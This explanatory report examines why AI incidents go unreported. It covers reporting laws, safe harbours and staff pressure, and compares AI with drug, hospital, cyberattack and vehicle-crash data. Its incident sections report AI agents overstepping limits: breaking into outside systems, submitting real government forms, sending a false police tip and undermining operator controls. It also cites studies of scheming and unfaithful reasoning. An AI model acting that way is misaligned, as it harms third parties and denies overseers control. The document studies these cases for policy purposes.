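In aviation, the FAA alone has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians, according to Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. An event that one group keeps quiet about may therefore be reported by another. Wei and Heim also explain that voluntary schemes tend to be separate from those that punish, because learning from incidents requires people to speak freely and the prospect of a fine discourages that.

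*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents. It cites healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. GovAI recommends trying one out for developers that report incidents early and candidly. It also recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, along with independent investigations of the most serious cases.

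*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protection from any liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, the paper suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Developers could then lose money by withholding reports, although somebody would still have to judge whether a developer that reported nothing was acting in good faith.

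A safe harbour for companies that report incidents could hurt victims. If a report protected a company from every lawsuit over an incident, a careless developer could avoid paying damages by reporting everything, which would weaken its reason to prevent harm. A narrower rule would stop victims from using the report itself in court but let them sue with evidence from elsewhere. This would preserve more of the incentive to be careful, but it would give the company less reason to report, since a report could still alert victims to harm they hadn't noticed. In the earlier example, a safe harbour that covered only the regulator's fine would not have persuaded the company to report.

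A confidential reporting scheme could greatly raise the share of incidents that a regulator hears about without changing the share that outside researchers can see. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". Those actors need not include the public. The regulator could close the gap by publishing totals without names.

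McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, because they already have ways to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to see such reports as an admission of liability. This is probably the easiest scheme to pass into law, but it would skew the data towards break-ins and leave out, say, most conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

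### Pressure on the people who notice

A company can report only what its staff are willing to pass on. In autumn 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety team members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, raised the question of whether its employees still felt free to pass information on. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

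OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the details. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and answers that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and Wang had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking to a news outlet concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra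 model. They also wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify limiting outside auditors' access.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in and brought in METR, which published a detailed report in August, before the dismissals, so the company didn't simply bury the incident. A company can also have good reasons to discipline staff who mishandle confidential material, including material about security weaknesses.

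A chilling effect could occur under either account, because it depends on what the remaining staff believe will happen to them. If they can't tell which conversations with an auditor would break the rules, their safest choice is to talk to auditors less. So far, the evidence for this effect at OpenAI comes only from the three people it dismissed, and nobody has published a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals. But the effect on the data could be large. If the share of incidents that employees pass on fell from 80% to 40%, the probability that the company reports an incident would halve, even if its managers published everything they heard.

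## What do AI reporting rules and known cases show about what goes unreported?

A developer's reasons for staying silent would matter less if the law required reporting. By late 2026, California and the European Union had reporting rules for the most advanced AI models, and other governments were preparing their own. But the best-known incidents of the year became public through voluntary announcements, victims and journalists, because most of the rules didn't clearly cover them.

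### Who has to report what

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, meaning those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The statute, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives these companies 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

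The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, summarises it as an incident that causes death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that it also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only if it occurs outside a test.

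| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | Death, injury, catastrophic damage, or dangerous deception outside a test |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours | Essentially the same |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | "Serious incidents" |
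| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days | "Serious incidents" |
| US federal guidance (October 2026) | AI developers | Three federal agencies | Voluntary | Agents that override their operator's controls, and near misses |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Investors | 4 business days after judging the incident material | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors |

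An Illinois law will also start in 2027, with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act took effect in August 2025. Article 73 was due to follow in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay the rules for the high-risk systems that article covers.

The US has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. According to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may not have to tell anyone unless the behaviour also exposes personal data, harms consumers or affects investors.

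The federal government began to change this in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes three steps taken within about a week. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

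As Hoefer explains, the guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines the limits or human oversight its operator had set up. The definition has no minimum level of harm, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause of the agent's behaviour. This definition is the broadest in the table, but developers are not required to follow it.

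### What a severity threshold removes

A severity threshold and concealment both leave incidents missing not at random. An analyst can allow for a threshold by estimating the failure rate only for incidents above it, where the reports are complete if every developer complies. With concealment, the remaining reports don't show what share of incidents is missing.

Suppose developers have 1,000 incidents, ten of them above the threshold. If the developers all comply, the regulator receives ten reports and knows that the count of severe incidents is complete. If they conceal six of the ten, the regulator receives four reports and cannot tell that any are missing.

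Even with full compliance, the reports provide little information about incidents below the threshold. Suppose a rule covers incidents that cost at least $10 million and produces ten reports. Those ten reports are consistent with about 1,000 incidents costing at least $100,000 if incidents become ten times as common with each tenfold fall in cost, or about 9,000 if they become 30 times as common.

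A very high threshold also makes it hard to check whether developers comply. If the industry averaged one qualifying incident every five years, honest developers would file no reports in about 82% of years, so a year without reports would do little to distinguish them from developers that conceal everything.

Some rules also exclude incidents for reasons unrelated to severity. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for relying on the computing power used in training, which is a poor measure of what an agent can do once it has tools and freedom to act. They add that developers often can't observe incidents involving models that others download and run. A law that requires developers to report incidents will miss these even if the developers are honest.

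Finally, a threshold is useful to an analyst only if it is clear which incidents meet it. In Europe, experts disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a "serious incident". Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say it arguably falls outside the definition, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. When the definition is this unclear, a company that wants to stay silent can often find a legal argument for it, and an analyst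 can't easily distinguish its silence from honest disagreement.

### How many reports has California received?

California does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Cal OES's web page for the state's reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what developers and members of the public can submit but gives no totals.

At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. According to a transcript published by the news site CalMatters, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES did not give a figure but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He also acknowledged that the state knew about the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not because of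 any legal duty to report. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The statute requires Cal OES to produce a yearly summary starting in January 2027, which will provide the first official count. The state will anonymise and aggregate the figures, so readers won't be able to compare developers. The summary will also cover only the reports that Cal OES has reviewed. The office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the total will partly depend on its workload. The law exempts the original reports from California's public records act, so researchers can't request them to fill in the details.

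The statute also doesn't require developers to report that they had no incidents, so a summary with no reports from developers would be hard to interpret. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. So far, the public has learned more about incidents from companies' own announcements than through SB 53.

### The incidents of 2026

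The Hugging Face incident prompted investigations on two continents but did not require a report in California. The Assembly's briefing paper says that OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21. KQED notes that, apart from the threshold, California's law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

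The table compares this case with six others that became public in the following months.

| Incident | Who found it | Delay | How outsiders learned | Did a rule require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | 12 days from the first hacking actions to OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not in California; disputed in the EU |
| Claude models breach three organisations (from April) | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic | Not in California |
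| Claude submits 20 visa applications (May and August) | Anthropic | Four to five months for the earliest | Anthropic | No clear US duty |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police (July) | Anthropic, in late September | About two months | Anthropic | No clear US duty |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | One month from discovery to telling the government | Email to a public inbox | No clear US duty |
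| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in an outside lab's test | Unclear | Nearly two months | Google, after a newspaper asked | No clear US duty |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website (May) | Unclear | More than three months | Reuters | Not in California |

Snow's list also included Meta, whose AI system had gained unauthorised access to another business's systems.

The visa applications show how a definition based on harm can miss a failure that interests safety researchers. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. All 20 applications were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer says the episode looks much like a control incident under the federal guidance, which came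 out days after Anthropic disclosed the episode. But it caused none of the harms that would trigger a report in California.

California's 15-day limit starts when an incident is discovered, so it doesn't limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic detected the July Philadelphia tip in late September and told the police in early October. The limit would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed the tip. It could shorten a delay like the one in the Australian case, where OpenAI knew for a month before it informed the government, and later apologised for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation.

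Delays also make recent months look safer than they were when analysts count incidents by the month they happened. An October 2026 incident that takes five months to surface will not appear in the data until March 2027. The table probably understates these delays, because it can't yet include incidents that take two years to emerge.

### What companies found when they looked back

Anthropic found its earliest cases because of a public disclosure by OpenAI. Two days after that disclosure, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day after seeing signs that Claude had reached the internet. It examined 141,006 test runs, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company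 blames a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The transcripts had been available since April, but nobody had recognised what some of them showed. One disclosure can lead to several others, which makes incident reports cluster in time. An analyst who counted incidents by announcement date would see a sudden rise in July 2026. Part of that rise came from Anthropic looking through old records, and the incidents went back at least three months.

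A larger search doesn't necessarily find many more incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider Anthropic scan found four cases, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. The scan was more than 3,000 times as large as the July review but produced only one more case. This is mildly reassuring about breaches of that kind but weaker evidence about other kinds of incident, since what a search finds depends on what it is designed to recognise. The visa applications and the police tip were different kinds of failure, and Anthropic disclosed them separately. Estimating a failure rate from such searches would also require knowing how many incidents each one missed.

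It is also unclear whether everyone missed these incidents. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, lawmakers wrote that Anthropic had not answered their question about whether anyone at the company or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. They also asked whether anyone had been responsible for reading the network logs. If an engineer saw odd traffic and didn't pass it on, internal reporting was part of the problem.

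Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research could not determine what the company should have done about it, because OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

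### Hidden incidents are not equally easy to find

Most known cases seem to be failures of detection, but this doesn't show that most unreported incidents are. A cooperative company can search its logs, find incidents that nobody noticed, and disclose them. A company that has deliberately concealed an incident will not disclose it, so the public is likely to learn of it only from a leak, a victim or a journalist.

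Suppose 100 incidents went unreported because developers overlooked 50 and concealed 50. Company reviews later uncover 20 of the overlooked incidents, while leaks and journalists uncover two of the concealed ones. Overlooked incidents then make up more than 90% of the known cases, although they are only half of the total.

In all seven rows of the table, an AI system affected another organisation, which gave somebody outside the developer a chance to notice. Outsiders would have no such chance if an agent tampered only with its developer's own systems. The published cases therefore can't show how common purely internal incidents are, though the federal guidance also counts these as control incidents.

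### Which harms do companies tell investors about?

Larger data sets can show whether silence varies with the type of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 publicly known incidents with company filings. They checked whether each company had reported the incident itself and whether it had warned investors about that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. They sorted both incidents and warnings into 24 types, using AI models whose labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

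For half of the incidents, the company had never mentioned the relevant type of risk. Companies had disclosed the risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or concentration of power.

The gap also appeared within companies, so differences in openness between them don't fully explain it. Among 13 companies involved in both types of incident, the share of incidents preceded by a warning was 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for social harms. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, warnings preceded 66% of system failures and 0% of social harms. Randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year showed that about 29% of social harms would have followed a warning if the type of harm made no difference, compared with the actual figure of 1%.

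Tesla had warned about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents and Meta before 41%. Outside the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents, the figure was 17%. Overall, the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

None of this measures concealment directly. Listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they can lawfully leave out harm that costs them nothing. The threshold for disclosure also rises with the size of the company, because a mistake that could ruin a start-up may be too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders.

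A warning isn't a report of an incident, either. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier cybersecurity research finding that companies' warnings predicted later breaches less well after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings regardless of their actual exposure. Their study also leaves out private companies and starts from incidents the public already knew about, so it can't show what companies do about incidents that never reached the press.

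### What users notice and post

Users have less reason than developers to hide an AI system's mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* takes advantage of this by searching X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seems to work covertly against someone's wishes or behave in related ways, such as ignoring direct instructions.

The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. An AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts matched each other.

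Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. This makes it less likely that the increase came purely from people talking more about scheming. But people may have started to post better evidence, and more people may have been using agents. The study has no usage figures, so it can't distinguish a higher failure rate from greater use.

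The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a score of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. Readers can see this because the researchers published the scores, but a regulator that receives only incidents above a legal threshold can't check how much that threshold affects its total.

Some types of behaviour were missing altogether. The researchers found no clear example on X of a model giving written reasoning that differed from how it had really reached an answer, although earlier experiments had caught models doing this. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice. Since models are known to be capable of this behaviour, its absence is some of the better evidence that what gets recorded depends on what users can detect. It doesn't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

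Some screenshots posted on X may be fake, some apparent scheming may be an ordinary bug, and the matching of duplicates was imperfect. The posts also can't reveal much about a developer's internal tests, where no customer is present to take a screenshot. The breaches that Anthropic found in its old transcripts would probably never have appeared in this data set.

### How the route to publication changes the picture

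For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Whether a record involved actual harm depended almost entirely on how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
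|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

This can create patterns that look like differences in risk. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, actual harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This gap alone doesn't show that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous, because the two groups' records came from different sources. Only 8% of the assistant records came from attacks or failures in real use, compared with 56% of the autonomous ones. Most of the assistant records were flaws that researchers had found before anyone was hurt. In a separate check on the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of routes to publication.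 The shares with actual harm were then 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

A few prolific sources also strongly affect the share of records involving actual harm. A single independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, even though the AI systems themselves are no more dangerous.

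The registry has weaknesses that could affect the labels too. The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's decisions, so the check doesn't show whether they would have agreed independently. The team searched in English. Its employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest the researchers acknowledge.

### Severity, detection or the developer?

The evidence that reporting depends on severity is strongest for the legal rules, which deliberately tie reporting to severity, and much weaker for voluntary disclosure. None of the seven cases in the table is known to have killed or injured anyone, so the table offers no extremely severe cases to compare with milder ones. Developers may have had no extremely severe incidents, or they may have hidden them. A death would be harder to hide than a misdirected form, but people might still not notice that AI was involved.

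OpenAI's three cases show how hard it is to isolate the effect of severity on disclosure. The company published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, sent notice of the Australian breach to a general inbox after a month, and apparently said nothing publicly about the German website until Reuters reported it. The most notorious incident received the fullest disclosure, contrary to what one would expect if the company mainly hid its worst failures. But Hugging Face had already announced that break-in, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence. Whether outsiders already know about an incident may affect disclosure as much as its severity does, though three cases are too few to tell.

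There is better evidence that some incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. In its July review, Anthropic found incidents that had been in its own transcripts for months, and it took about two months to notice the police tip. These cases show that even a company willing to publish its failures can miss them. They don't show what share of all unreported incidents went unnoticed, because concealed incidents are harder to find.

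Developers clearly differ a lot, but the number of known cases is a poor way to rank them by safety. Anthropic accounts for three of the seven rows in the table partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. In July, KQED named Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that had not revealed any containment failures. Models from both companies later appeared in the record, but those incidents may have happened after July, so they don't prove that either company was hiding something at the time. KQED also named Mistral, xAI and several Chinese developers. None of the cases described here shows whether their silence reflects safer systems, less searching or a decision not to publish.

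## What did independent checks of self-reports find?

Outsiders can rarely search an AI developer's logs, so they can't easily check its incident reports against a second count. Researchers have done this for drug side effects, harm to hospital patients and road crashes, and more roughly for cyberattacks. Their results suggest how much self-reports leave out and whether the missing events tend to be milder or more severe.

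### Drug side effects

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to a local, regional or national system. To measure how many cases go unreported, researchers collect their own data on side effects and check which cases the system received. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of cases went unreported.

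In the middle half of the estimates, doctors left 82% to 98% of side effects unreported. To estimate the total number of side effects, an analyst has to divide the number of reports by the share that doctors did report, which ran from 18% down to 2%. A hundred reports would therefore represent about 560 side effects at one end of the range and 5,000 at the other.

In some settings, serious side effects were more likely to be reported. In five of the ten studies from general practice, the median unreported share was 80% for serious side effects and 95% for all side effects. Doctors were therefore about four times as likely to report a serious side effect as an average one. If patients had 1,000 side effects, 100 of them serious, doctors would report 50 at those rates, 20 of them serious. Serious side effects would then make up 40% of the reports, compared with 10% of all side effects.

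In five of the eight hospital studies, by contrast, the median unreported share was still 95% for serious side effects. Another 19 studies each covered a particular drug and a particular serious reaction, and their median was 85%.

Whether a drug reaction gets reported can depend more on where it happens than on how severe it is. The review article *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. In a study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre, 71.6% of cases were reported. Both groups had severe reactions, so severity can't explain much of the gap.

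The second count also misses events. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, divided the number of British doctors' reports of side effects that led to hospital treatment by the number of such cases in hospital statistics. For 20 types of side effect, the ratio ranged from 0% to 130%. For fatal ones it ranged from 7% to 168%, which suggests that doctors reported deaths more reliably. A ratio above 100% means that the hospital statistics missed cases too, or classified them differently. A figure such as 94% is therefore the unreported share of the events that the checkers found, and the unreported share of all events could be higher.

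### Harm in hospitals

Hospitals ask staff to report harm to patients, and they also keep notes on every patient, whether or not anything went wrong. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, used those notes to check the reports. They randomly selected 795 patient records from October 2004 at three large US hospitals with well-developed safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote. When reviewers found one, they investigated whether medical care had harmed the patient, and a doctor confirmed the result.

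This search found 354 cases of harm. Software that scanned the hospitals' discharge codes found another 35, and staff reports added only four. Staff reports contributed 1% of the 393 cases, even though the hospitals had invested heavily in safety.

Staff reported two of the 33 most severe cases (6%) and two of the other 360 (0.6%). The most severe cases involved lasting harm, emergency measures to keep the patient alive, or death. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and none concerned the eight deaths. Classen and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting did not seem any better at finding severe harm.

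The study defined harm broadly, including complications that nobody could have prevented. Staff may never have thought of many of these complications as reportable. By that definition, a third of admissions involved harm, compared with 3.9% in a well-known earlier study in New York that counted only more serious events. The institute that developed the trigger method partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

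The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked a more representative sample in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The sample was 780 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and doctors reviewed the patients' records and found 302 cases of harm. The investigators asked the hospitals which of these cases staff had reported internally, and received answers about 293. Staff had reported 40 of those, or about 14%.

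Severity made no clear difference to whether staff reported a case. They had reported two of the 18 cases that ended in permanent disability or death. About 2.5 would be expected if they reported severe and mild cases equally often. The unreported cases included four patients who bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs.

The type of event mattered much more. Staff had reported every patient fall, because hospitals train them to, but only one of 17 catheter-related harms. For 62% of all the events, hospital managers thought that staff had not seen anything reportable, often because there was no obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. For another 25%, staff normally reported that type of event but had not this time. These explanations suggest that staff failed to recognize reportable events rather than concealed them, but the managers who gave them had an interest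 in an innocent explanation. The hospitals may also have failed to find or hand over some reports two years after the events, in which case staff reported more than 14% of the events.

A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm to Medicare patients in October 2018. The newer figure also counts harm as captured if other monitoring systems picked it up, so it doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Periop Leader (2025) adds that hospitals missed lasting and temporary harm at similar rates.

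As part of the same investigation, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harm events that hospitals already knew about. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported five. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The legal requirement seems to have increased reporting, but hospitals still reported only a third of the events it covered, compared with about 9% of the rest. Because hospitals knew about only half of all harm events, outside authorities learned of roughly 6% of them.

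### Cyberattacks that outsiders revealed

Hospital staff usually report to their own employer. A company that discloses a cyberattack tells its customers and investors, and probably somebody who will sue. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them into three groups:

| | Attacks | Average severity (0 to 10) | Share price change around the news |
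|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack first | 143 | 4.32 | −0.33% |
| Company knew, stayed silent, and outsiders revealed it | 47 | 4.92 | −1.47% |
| Outsiders revealed it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | 3.08 | +0.27% |

Adjusted for movements in the wider market, share prices fell by 3.56% over a month after a withheld attack was revealed and by 0.72% after a company disclosed an attack itself. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

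The evidence is weaker than the gap in share prices suggests. The difference in the severity index could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09), and companies published their own damage estimates for only 13 of the withheld attacks. Share prices may also fall because investors dislike the concealment, though Amir and colleagues tried to adjust for this and still found an effect. The study also includes only withheld attacks that somebody discovered, which is the hardest problem to fix. Customers are more likely to notice the theft of millions of card numbers than a small leak, so the attacks that stayed secret may have been milder than the 47 in the study.

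The conclusion also depends on keeping the "immaterial" attacks separate. Separating them makes sense for judging whether companies broke the rules, because companies have no duty to tell investors about trivial attacks. But an analyst who relied on companies' disclosures would have missed both groups. Together, the 133 attacks that companies had not disclosed first have a lower average severity than the disclosed ones (about 3.7) and almost the same average price change (−0.34%). These averages hide the fact that companies seem to have left out both the worst attacks and the most trivial ones.

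The study cannot show what share of attacks went undisclosed, because nobody knows how many stayed secret. Its 40% figure, which readers could mistake for that share, is how likely investors must think an attack is before a company prefers to disclose it. Amir and colleagues derive the figure from Dye's model of disclosure, in which a company reveals a loss if it is smaller than the amount investors already deduct for attacks the company might be hiding. They assume that losses are spread evenly between zero and that amount, so the amount is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average withheld loss of 3.56% gives 40%.

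Companies that stayed silent about cyber-attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and more reported weaknesses in their internal controls. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), three researchers suggest that the real reason for silence is probably the lawsuits that follow almost every disclosure. Yet technology companies, which they treat as facing a higher risk of lawsuits, were more common among those that disclosed. The researchers argue that legal risk also worsens the consequences of getting caught hiding an attack, but they acknowledge that technology companies may simply be better at discovering attacks.

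### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, a standing order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes. It covers driverless vehicles and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes how the rules changed in June 2025:

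| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, hospital treatment, pedestrians and cyclists | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Less serious driverless crashes | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage should exceed $1,000, and in some other cases |
| A month with nothing to report | File a statement confirming this | File nothing |
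| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports it | One report is usually enough |

NHTSA wanted to cut paperwork and focus on the reports that had been most useful for finding defects. But its reporting changes make trends harder to interpret, because the number of reports could fall in mid-2025 even if safety stayed the same. NHTSA also dropped the monthly statement, in which companies could confirm that they had nothing to report. When a company files nothing now, it is unclear whether it had no incidents or failed to report them.

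The rule change affects the fall in the driverless crash rate that Mengesha and colleagues calculated, from 9.4 reports per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. If 60% of the 2025 miles came after the change, and the new rules removed a fifth of the reports from then on, the 2025 rate under the old rules would have been about 6.1, a fall of 35% instead of 43%. The new rules would have had to remove about 70% of later reports to explain the whole fall, which seems unlikely.

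Duplicate reports, by contrast, can inflate the count. NHTSA warns on its crash data page that some chart totals may exceed the number of crashes, partly because different companies can report the same crash.

A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice of it. A robotaxi operator will usually know within minutes. A carmaker whose customers own the cars may have to rely on the data each car sends back, or on a complaint. The order does not require the owners to report crashes. Two carmakers' crash reports can therefore differ because one collects more data from its cars.

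Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, filed timely but misleading reports about a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in a consent order with NHTSA in September 2024. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

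In this case, a count of crashes would have been correct, but an analysis of their severity or cause would have missed the car's most dangerous mistake. The record had no blank field to show that anything was missing. The omission was discovered because the car's cameras had recorded the dragging and other people had reason to ask for the video.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. The audit was also meant to establish whether any reports were still missing. Such delays, which also occur in disclosures of AI incidents, make recent months look safer than they were.

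### Correcting the human side of the comparison

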